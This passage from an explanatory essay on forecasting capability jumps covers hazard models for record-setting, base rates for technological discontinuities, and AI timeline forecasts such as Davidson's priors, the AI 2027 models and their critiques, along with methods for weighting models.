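Under a gamma distribution with a shape above 1, by contrast, the chance of a record soon rises as a silence gets longer. The table gives the chance of a record in the next 20 attempts for the model of resets and refinements, after 1,000 attempts in total, and for a process of three equal stages that takes 100 attempts on average.

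| Attempts since the last record | Resets and refinements | Three equal stages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51% | 10% |
| 50 | 30% | 20% |
| 200 | 11% | 36% |

The stage model treats time without a record as hidden progress towards the next one. In the record model, failed attempts do nothing to help later ones, and 200 of them are evidence that the current best is hard to beat. A forecaster who applied the stage model to these contests would therefore become more confident that a record was coming as the chance of one fell.

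A gamma distribution with a shape parameter below 1 has a falling hazard, as the record model does, but its hazard levels off at a positive constant, while the record model's keeps falling towards zero. The Lomax distribution is closer to the record model because it has a power-law tail.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Pooling easy and hard tasks could produce both the heavy tail and the tendency of long waits without a record to predict further waiting, even if each task had a constant chance of a record per attempt. It would also make the variance in the number of records grow as the square of the mean. The mixture fails to match only the growth in the total number of records, because its total would rise in proportion to attempts. It could match that too if all tasks also became gradually harder.

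The better evidence for refinement comes from a rule change in programming contests on hard computing problems. Participants could at first see and copy every solution, but the organisers later hid all solutions for the first two days. Yin and Wang found about 2.3 times as many records in open phases as in closed ones over equally long intervals. Records also sped up within the later contests once the solutions became visible. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can't explain this speedup, because the tasks did not change, and a general slowdown would have made records less frequent.

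In closed data science contests, the current record holder set new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/n. The model predicts this gap because only the record holder can refine the best solution. But record holders are probably also better at the task, so access to the best solution may explain only part of the gap.

The power law itself is less certain. Yin and Wang acknowledge that power laws are hard to establish from data, and they also check how the current silence compares with the number of attempts so far. If the tail were thin, the silence's share of all attempts should shrink towards zero, but in their data it stayed nearly constant. This is good evidence for long silences, though it doesn't favour their model over plain random draws. Under random draws, the last record is equally likely to be any of the n attempts, so the silence takes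 up half of them on average, however large n is.

Counting a wait from every attempt also gives long gaps more weight. Suppose four successive records come after gaps of 5, 5, 10 and 80 attempts. The average gap is 25, but 80 of the 100 starting points lie in the longest gap, so the average wait from a starting point is about 33. If records arrived at a steady long-run pace, a power-law exponent of 2 to 3 for waits counted this way would correspond to 3 to 4 for the gaps. The difference affects the CV, because a power law has infinite variance when its exponent is 3 or less and finite variance above that. Counting from every attempt is the right method for someone who arrives at an arbitrary point in a contest and wants to know how long the next record will take, but comparing the gaps with a gamma distribution requires counting each gap once.

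All of these problems are worse for AI. Benchmarks have 27 attempts on average, so a typical one has too few to tell whether a tail follows a power law over waits of hundreds of attempts. The AI data come from Papers with Code, a website that listed published results. Failed experiments that went unpublished are probably missing, which would make the true number of attempts between records larger than the recorded number.

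### From attempts to years

A heavy tail in attempts can disappear entirely in calendar time. Suppose attempts are random draws from a fixed distribution and the total number so far, n, grows at a rate g per year. After t years the total is $n e^{gt}$, so the probability of no record in that time is

$$\frac{n}{n e^{gt}} = e^{-gt}.$$

The wait for the next record, measured in years, is exactly exponentially distributed. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, the hazard is 0.69 per year and the mean wait is 1.4 years, however long the current record has stood. The hazard per attempt, however, falls steeply.

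Growth in the number of attempts also matters under the model of resets and refinements. Suppose a benchmark has had 100 attempts, with no record in the last 30. The chance of a record next year is 50% if there are 20 more attempts and 96% if there are 200. For a forecaster, the number of upcoming attempts is more important than the time since the last record.

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) analysed 1,731 world records from 25 categories of speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla proved that if records come from random draws at a constant rate, the gaps between them grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 each time. For example, if 10% of draws would beat the current record, beating it takes ten draws on average. Typically,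 only 5% of draws would beat the new record, so beating that one takes twenty. The real gaps were roughly constant or grew slowly, so Erdil and Sevilla rejected the random-draw theory for both speedruns and benchmarks.

Faster sampling could reconcile the random-draw model with the data, as the formula above shows. Erdil and Sevilla objected that anyone free to choose both the sampling rate and the distribution can fit any sequence of records. Three years later, Yin and Wang counted the attempts directly, so they didn't have to choose a sampling rate. Records still accumulated faster than random draws would produce, so growing effort can't be the whole explanation, and the attempts themselves must be getting better.

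The power law in the title of the 2023 paper describes the size of improvements rather than the waits between them. On machine-learning benchmarks, the tenth improvement was typically about 27% as large as the first, measured in log-odds. In speedrunning, it was about 12% as large. Sizes varied greatly around this trend, and Erdil and Sevilla estimated that about one in 50 improvements would be ten times larger than the recent norm.

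Their model predicted the size of the next improvement on 254 benchmarks with an error of 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for always predicting no change. The test assumed that another improvement would come, so it only evaluated predictions of size. The benchmark data end in November 2021, and no benchmark had more than 13 improvements, so the one-in-50 figure relies on pooling many short sequences. That figure is a useful historical estimate, but current benchmarks may behave differently.

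### Electronic components by year

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (October 2026), M'Hamdi and Jeong measured waits in calendar years, using 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they defined the frontier as the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached. If that level dropped in a later year, they kept the frontier at its previous high. They counted a gain of more than about 26% between successive usable years as an advance.

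M'Hamdi and Jeong selected 29 capabilities by hand, and 49 of the 63 episodes of advance in them (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. This is not strong evidence for sudden progress, because rare events usually occur alone. In the study's wider panel of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in 11% of the observed years. If advances had been scattered independently at that rate, about 89% of episodes would have lasted one year. The hand-picked capabilities may have advanced more often, which would lower the expected share. M'Hamdi and Jeong say that establishing a punctuated process would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

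Their direct tests of timing are more relevant here. The wider panel had 109 complete waits between advances, and the average CV was 0.79 among the 21 capabilities with at least two such waits. These capabilities had only about three waits each, and samples that small usually give a CV below 1 even when the process is memoryless, so it would be a mistake to treat this average as 1.6 apparent stages.

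The hazard appeared to fall by about 9% for each year since the last advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested this by shuffling the dates of advances within each capability. Shuffling over the whole period gave a borderline p-value of 0.048. Shuffling only within eight-year blocks, which preserves some of the slow changes in the overall pace, gave a p-value of 0.716. There is therefore little reason to reject a constant hazard once the pace is allowed to drift. However, the study does not establish that the hazard is constant, because it left out censored waits and did not fit exponential or Erlang distributions.

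Adding information about the market did not improve the forecasts. M'Hamdi and Jeong compared a model that used four measures of the frontier's own history with one that added twenty indicators of products, manufacturers and competition. They scored each by its AUC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen advance above a randomly chosen year without one. The extra indicators lowered the AUC by 0.042 on average and reduced it in 15 of 19 test years.

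The larger model was also badly overconfident. When it predicted a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time. Some early fits had as few as 55 training examples, so twenty more variables may have been too many. The study also had no data on prices or sales, which might have been more informative. Even so, the result is a good reason to require any forecast based on funding, competition or the number of AI laboratories to beat one based on past advances alone.

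### How often large discontinuities happen

Forecasters who have no sequence of records for a capability often start from a base rate across technologies, usually taken from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020). The investigation examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Twelve trends (32%) contained at least one jump that was worth more than a century of progress and stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Ten events caused these jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, which represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight.

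The researchers chose trends they thought might contain discontinuities, so they describe the result as a loose upper bound. It also depends on how they extrapolated. The steamship *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the frequency of these large, clear jumps in three ways, which lead to very different forecasts. They occurred about 0.001 times per trend per year, made up 1.4% of new data points, and accounted for 14% of total progress in an average trend. For a benchmark that will see 20 new best scores over the next five years, the yearly rate gives a 0.5% chance of a large discontinuity, while the rate per data point gives about 25%. The yearly rate is low partly because some trends cover thousands of years in which very little happened. For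 a field that moves as fast as AI, the rate per data point is probably the better starting point, although the selection of trends inflates it.

Some of the jumps were predictable. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly far enough. In 1919 their range reached the width of the ocean, and the record speed roughly quadrupled. Grace suggests that anyone watching the speed and range of rockets could likewise have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles caused. An AI capability that needs several skills at once could behave the same way, and tracking the weakest skill would then be more useful than waiting for the final score to rise.

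Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, a sharp change happened at the same time as a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, further fast progress is more likely after a jump, and an analyst shouldn't treat successive jumps as independent.

In 2025, Google DeepMind used this history to support a central assumption of its safety planning, that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps if computing power and research effort grow smoothly. This assumption lets the company test safeguards on existing systems and improve them step by step. The assumption still allows for sudden gains on narrow tasks and for very rapid change in calendar time, because AI that does research could make research effort grow very fast.

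The historical search supports this only weakly. Only two of its trends, chess ratings and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes discontinuities harder to find in a fast-moving field. The jump that came with reasoning models in 2024 was worth about nine months of earlier progress on Epoch AI's index, far below the ten-year minimum. Yet a sudden gain of a few years' progress could make some safeguards obsolete.

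### The dispute over the base rate

AI Impacts calls the base rate for large discontinuities "extremely low" in its discussion of AGI. Sempere, a forecasting researcher, argued for a higher rate in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. To avoid picking technologies because they looked discontinuous, he took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories and judged each one, mostly by reading its article. He found a discontinuity in 19, a possible one in 13 and probably none in 18. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

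Sempere's standard was looser than that of AI Impacts, and he guessed that a third of the 12 would pass the stricter test, which would lower the rate to 8%. A commenter from AI Impacts roughly checked this guess using the eight cases that appeared on both lists. AI Impacts had found large, clear discontinuities in three of them, which is close to a third, but eight cases is a very small sample.

The same commenter pointed out that a broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, so it has more chances to show a discontinuity than a narrow one such as condoms. When Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow fields, 24% of each group had big discontinuities. Another commenter objected to the whole exercise because researchers with enough hindsight can make almost any development look continuous. Whether people could have seen the change coming matters more when they are deciding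 how to prepare.

The two sides disagree less about yearly rates. Sempere expects about 10% of technologies to ever have a large and clear discontinuity, and he gives those technologies about a 1% chance of one each year. The overall rate is therefore about 0.1% per year, the same as in the AI Impacts data. For AI, he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, but described this adjustment as unprincipled.

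The 1% figure comes from 11 waits, measured from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later: 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. Their mean is 88 years and their CV is 0.58, so the apparent number of stages is about three. But if events are scattered evenly over a fixed window, the waits from the start of the window also have a CV of 0.58. The apparent stages could easily come from observing two or three centuries and keeping only the technologies in which an event happened.

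The average of 88 years leaves out the 38 technologies without a big discontinuity, which are censored. If each of those 38 had been observed for 150 years, the 11 discontinuities would have occurred in about 6,700 years of waiting, which gives a hazard of 0.16% per year instead of 1.1%. Sempere allows for this by multiplying by the share of technologies that ever have a discontinuity. Quoting the 1% alone overstates the risk for a technology that may never have one.

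### Using records to forecast AI

Record data are most useful for predicting the next improvement on a benchmark where systems already score above zero and many people are trying. If the forecaster can count attempts, a falling hazard is the best default. If only dates are available, a hazard that varies only with the amount of effort is a reasonable start. None of these data sets supports a gamma distribution with a shape above 1 as a default, whether waiting time is measured in attempts or in years.

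Records can't be used to predict when an AI system will first do something no system can do yet, because there are no earlier records to work from. Most records are also too small to count as capability jumps. One way to estimate the wait for a jump is to multiply the average time between records by the average number of records per large jump. Erdil and Sevilla estimated that one record in 50 is a tenfold improvement. At that rate, the average wait for a tenfold improvement would be 12.5 years on a benchmark with a new record every three months, and about four years on one with a new record every month.

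If the size of each record is independent of its timing and of earlier sizes, the wait for a rare large one is close to memoryless. The number of records before a large one is random in the same way as the number of die rolls before a six, and the irregular gaps between records largely average out if they have a finite mean. A constant hazard could therefore be a good model for capability jumps even where the hazard of ordinary records falls. It would be a poor model if large gains come in clusters, as Grace's observation about growth rates suggests, or if typical improvements keep shrinking and the forecaster is predicting a gain of a fixed absolute size.

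## Turning a model into a forecast

Once a model has a survival function, the forecast follows directly. After t years without a jump, the chance of one within the next s years is

$$1 - \frac{S(t+s)}{S(t)}.$$

Dividing by S(t) excludes the cases in which the jump has already happened by time t. The table applies the formula to the coming year for three models, each with a mean wait of six years: an exponential, an Erlang with three stages averaging two years each, and a Lomax with shape 3 and scale 12, which describes an exponential wait with an uncertain rate.

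| Years already waited | Exponential | Three-stage Erlang | Lomax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1.4% | 21% |
| 6 | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| 12 | 15% | 31% | 12% |

For the Erlang distribution, S(6) is 0.423 and S(7) is 0.321, so if no jump has occurred in the first six years, the chance of one in the seventh is 1 − 0.321/0.423, or 24%.

Someone who knows only the mean wait could therefore defend any probability from about 1% to 21% for the first year. After six years without a jump, the exponential and the Lomax happen to give about the same probability for the next year, but over the next five years the exponential gives 57%, the Lomax 52% and the Erlang 79%.

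Most public AI forecasts concern the date when AI reaches a named level of ability, whether by a jump or steadily. The formula works in both cases. The hard part is finding a defensible S(t). Forecasters have tried to estimate it with base rates, lists of missing steps, and leading indicators.

### Base rates without stages

The least demanding method uses only the length of the silence. Suppose the hazard is constant but unknown, and the forecaster starts by treating every rate λ as equally likely. A rate of λ gives T silent years with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$, so rates that make the silence likely get more weight. The chance of a further s years without a jump is then

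$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (T+s)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda} = \frac{T}{T+s},$$

and the chance of a jump in that time is s/(T + s). After ten silent years, for example, there is a 50% chance of a jump in the next ten.

This is a time-invariant version of Laplace's rule of succession. The original rule applies to separate trials that share an unknown chance of success. After N failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(N + 2). The first trial therefore gets a 50% chance whether a trial is a day or a year, so early forecasts depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. The continuous version avoids this problem because it doesn't divide time into trials.

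AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the continuous rule gives a 16/80, or 20%, chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Yearly trials give almost the same figure. The rule does much worse when T is close to zero, because it makes immediate success almost certain. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that yearly trials would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of the workshop.

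Tom Davidson set out to repair this in his 2021 report on semi-informative priors for Coefficient Giving, which was then called Open Philanthropy. His main change was to choose the chance of success on the first trial, p, instead of accepting 50%. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next s trials after T failures becomes

$$\frac{s}{b+T+s}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{p} - 1.$$

One can think of b as the number of failures the forecaster imagines seeing before the real ones began. If p is 1/300, b is 299, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 16/379, or about 4%. The waiting time follows a discrete relative of the Lomax distribution with shape 1, so its mean is infinite.

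Another setting, the number of "virtual successes", controls how fast failures lower the estimate. In Epoch AI's example, an estimate that starts at 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 failures with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly used one virtual success and found that reasonable alternatives made little difference.

The first-trial probability makes much more difference, and no data determine it directly. Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 per calendar year after looking at how often other ambitious research fields had reached their goals and how often technologies had transformed work and society. The start date matters mainly when this probability is high. At 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance by 2036 from 9% to 12%.

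Davidson also tried other definitions of a trial. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. In another, it is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, so both definitions give many more trials before 2036.

| One trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
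|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

His central forecast gave each clock a weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. The weights alone give 0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%) = 8.1%, close to his final figure of 8% by 2036. Other settings he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

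The main limit of this approach is that the model updates only on failure to develop AGI, so its forecast for a fixed date can only fall. Repeating the calendar-year calculation at the end of 2026 gives 10/379, or 2.6%, even though AI systems have improved enormously since 2021. Davidson did present the result as a starting point that other evidence should change. In 2022 Epoch AI criticised the near-term probabilities as too high, because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. That objection has held up poorly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except company leaders had expected too little.

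The 8% is still useful for judging how much other evidence a higher forecast would require. Moving from 8% to 50% requires evidence about 12 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Someone who has watched AI progress since 2021 might well think they have such evidence, but they should be able to say what it is.

Davidson also tried a version in which researchers had to reach several goals in sequence. This lowered the probability in the first few decades but barely changed the figure for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many of the goals researchers had already reached. Including a sequence of goals affects a forecast much more when the forecaster specifies which ones remain.

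### A list of gaps to cross

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, were willing to say so. Their forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. It concerned the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. Their more detailed method had four steps:

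1. Forecast when AI will reach roughly the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with clear scores.
2. List the gaps between that point and a superhuman coder, defining each milestone as strictly harder than the last so that AI must cross the gaps in order.
3. Give each gap an 80% interval, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and draw its size at random from a matching distribution.
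4. Add the gaps, shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up research, and adjust for delays such as the time between internal use and public release.

Lifland's estimates show how uncertain the sizes were.

| Gap | Median, months | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 2 to 144 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 |
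| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 1 to 48 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 1 to 30 |

The wide intervals keep an early arrival plausible, even though this looks like a stage model with seven stages, which would normally make one very unlikely. The last six gaps have log-normal sizes, and even if they were independent, their sum would have a mean of 68 months and a CV of about 1.5. The apparent number of stages is then about 0.5, fewer than the one stage of a memoryless wait. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that the sizes rise and fall together, which makes the total more variable. The 80% interval for Lifland's version ran from 2025 to beyond 2050, with a median of 2028.

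The "anything else" row sensibly left room for obstacles missing from the list, but its size was a guess. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch put it at 14.7 months, compared with Lifland's 5.5 and Jurkovic's 3. With FutureSearch's forecasts, the same method gave a median of 2032. The forecasters were far apart even though they shared a list of stages.

### The dispute over the curve

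The simpler of the two methods in *Timelines Forecast* drew more criticism. It started from METR's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes, meaning that AI completed tasks of that length 80% of the time. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, and Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. Both expected the horizon's first doubling to take about 4.5 months. They gave 40 to 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

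The computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, showed that this curve fixes the date almost regardless of where AI starts. The doubling times form a geometric series, so infinitely many doublings take

$$\frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

Growing the horizon from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. On Lifland's median settings, before other adjustments, this takes 73 months with a constant doubling time and 37 months on the accelerating curve. Starting instead at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, would add 13 years on the constant curve but less than eight months on the accelerating one. A reader who reran the full simulation with that starting point found that the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

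titotal also objected that the forecasters had allowed no uncertainty in the 10% figure, despite its large effect, and that they had hardly tested the model against data. The forecasters answered in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They accepted that the model had bugs. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic had found, along with some smaller problems, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. It cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

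They kept the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential for AI to reach that point. They also expected very long tasks to depend on the same planning skills, so that learning some of them would help with the rest. These are decent reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they give little guidance on when it will start or how strong it will be, and the forecast date depends on both.

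The forecasters' broader defence was that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right, provided readers can see which assumptions produce the date. Here, the date depended heavily on a single percentage in a table.

### The model that replaced it

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, replaced its forecast with a more elaborate simulation, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The simulation projects computing power, research staff and better algorithms instead of adding up a list of gaps, and research speeds up as AI improves. An "automated coder" arrives when the METR time horizon reaches a level the forecaster chooses. The simulation then follows AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from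 them, until AI can replace all human AI researchers. Each run uses a different random set of parameters.

With median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder about five years later than the old one had with its accelerating curve. Lifland and his colleagues broke the difference down roughly as follows:

| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | 2 years later |
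| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as staff | 1 year later |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year later |

Most of the revision therefore came from changing the model's structure rather than from new evidence about AI. More random sampling in the original model could not have revealed the problem, because every run used the same faulty structure.

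The new model is also sensitive to some of its assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. It notes that one parameter in the larger model, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the AI Futures Project forecasts with Lifland, found a smaller effect with his own settings. Replacing the accelerating trend with a plain exponential delayed his forecast by five years, to 2034. Also shortening the doubling time to about four months, as seen more recently, brought it back to 2030.

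AI Futures Project's next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts earlier instead. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters shortened their doubling times because new models had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

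By November 2026, AI progress had outpaced the model's predictions. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had about doubled to calculate that AI itself accounted for a speedup of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. They then kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, one that makes all human AI researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. When they also required the speedup in May 2026 to have been only 1.2 times, the predicted date moved later because this implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

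Discarding histories that don't match the evidence is the right way to update a simulation. But when more than 96% of them fail to match, the rest may match because of an unusual combination of parameters, not because the model accurately describes how AI research speeds up. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. Their forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 is therefore better supported by the agreement with the simple extrapolations than by the filtered model.

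They went further, giving a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait often think that the next step depends on something else, such as collecting data in other fields. The question is whether successive stages are independent. If one stage finishes early because every stage is easier than expected, the next will probably be quick too. But if the stages have separate bottlenecks, finishing one early does not shorten the next. The model assumes that the stages are strongly connected, and the METR report does not test that assumption.

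### Indicators that move first

Direct evidence of partial progress can raise a forecast far more than years without a jump. In the three-stage Erlang with a mean of six years, the chance of a jump in the first year is 1.4%. Observing the first stage finish raises the chance for the following year to 9%, and observing the second finish raises it to 39%. Six years without a jump, and with no stage seen to finish, raise it only to 24%.

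A useful indicator has to change before the jump, as some measures of hidden progress in small networks do. The forecaster also needs to know how fast the indicator will change and what level it will have reached at the jump. Time horizons meet the first two requirements reasonably well but the third poorly, since forecasters' estimates of the time horizon needed for automated coding range from weeks to many years.

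Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two indicators: AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift was their favourite because its final level is easier to estimate. In the simple version of their method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

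$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which ends in about May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Final uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 |

The starting point matters a great deal and is hard to measure, while the final level matters rather little, as the forecasters had hoped. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, employees reported an average uplift of about 4, which is probably too high.

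All three indicators gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three also fed into the same larger model of computing power and research. Within three months, Lifland and his colleagues had moved their forecasts sharply forward.

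Indicators can also become hard to read when they matter most. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from 5 for the previous leader, and the forecast already looked much too low to Cotra. But the 95% interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. A forecast that starts from such a measurement has to account for this error, and the original *AI 2027* model did not do so for its 15-minute starting point.

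Even an accurate indicator may have the wrong relationship to the event. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The method could still work if the gap stayed at 33 times, which is about five doublings and would delay the event by about 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, which would mean that the benchmark trend also overstates the pace of progress.

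A written scenario can also serve as an indicator. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared measured progress with the dates in their scenario and found that progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Stretching the scenario's remaining timeline to match that pace gives a quick forecast. This relies on the strong assumption that the later dates are off by the same proportion as the earlier ones, even though progress accelerates in the scenario.

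When models still score zero on a task, fine-tuning smaller models may help predict when the ability will appear. The analyst fine-tunes a series of models on the task and notes how capable a model must be for the fine-tuning to succeed. The analyst then repeats this with less and less fine-tuning and extrapolates the threshold to no fine-tuning. The method depends on fine-tuning revealing the same ability that would later appear without it. If fine-tuning teaches a shortcut instead, as heavy repetition did in the networks of Zucchet and colleagues, the forecast will be too early.

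### Weighting several models

No single method here is reliable enough to use alone. Davidson gave each version of his model a starting weight, then reduced the weight of versions that had given AGI by 2020 a higher probability. The same procedure works for any set of models. After t years without a jump, each model's weight is proportional to its starting weight times its own S(t).

| Model | Weight at the start | S(6) | Weight after six years | Chance in the next year |
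|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 33% | 0.37 | 34% | 15% |
| Three-stage Erlang | 33% | 0.42 | 39% | 24% |
| Lomax | 33% | 0.30 | 27% | 15% |

The combined chance is 0.34 × 15% + 0.39 × 24% + 0.27 × 15%, or about 19%. Six years without a jump hardly changed the weights, because such a gap is almost equally likely under models with the same mean wait. The final weights therefore still mostly reflect the forecaster's initial judgement, so each model's result is worth publishing next to the combined one.

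A forecast should also account for uncertainty about the model's parameters. Suppose a project has three equal stages and is equally likely to take three or nine years on average. The overall average is six years, but the chance of a jump in the first year is 4.3%, compared with 1.4% if the average were known to be six. The chance is higher because the average might be only three years. After six years without a jump, the probability of a three-year average has fallen from 50% to 8%, and the chance of a jump in the next year is 16%, compared with 24% for a known six-year average.

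A common mistake is to calculate the chance of a jump in the next year under each version and average the results with the original weights. This gives 33%, twice the correct figure, because half the weight still goes to a version that is almost ruled out by the absence of a jump so far. A simulation can avoid this by drawing complete sets of parameters, simulating the wait for each and discarding every run in which the jump would already have happened. The forecast is the share of the remaining runs with a jump in the period of interest. Parameters that tend to vary together, such as the pace of successive stages, should also vary together in the draws.

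More data will not always narrow a forecast. AI Futures Project expects its uncertainty to shrink generally as evidence comes in, but thinks it might grow if the wait looks longer, because the probability would spread over more distant years. With the Lomax distribution in the first table, six years without a jump raise the expected remaining wait from six years to nine.

### Leaving room for never

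Under all three models in the first table, the jump happens eventually. A forecaster who doubts this can give some probability to the jump never happening on the path being modelled. Suppose this probability starts at 10% and each of the three models starts at 30%.

| Years already waited | Probability of never | Chance in the next year, with "never" | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11% | 13% |
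| 6 | 23% | 14% | 19% |
| 12 | 51% | 8% | 17% |

At first the allowance makes little difference, but after twelve years it halves the forecast, even though the forecaster has learned only that the jump has not come. The starting figure therefore matters more when the forecast will be used for a long time.

Published allowances vary in size and form. Davidson's central forecast gave a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI even in 2050. The August 2026 model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Allowing an 11 to 14% chance that the model's path does not lead to an automated coder would have had about the same effect.

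If current methods stall, researchers will try others that may succeed, so the forecaster can assign the set-aside probability to a slower model instead of to "never". A base rate like Davidson's suits the slower model because it doesn't depend on the trends that would have failed. The forecaster then keeps a small remainder in case no method works.

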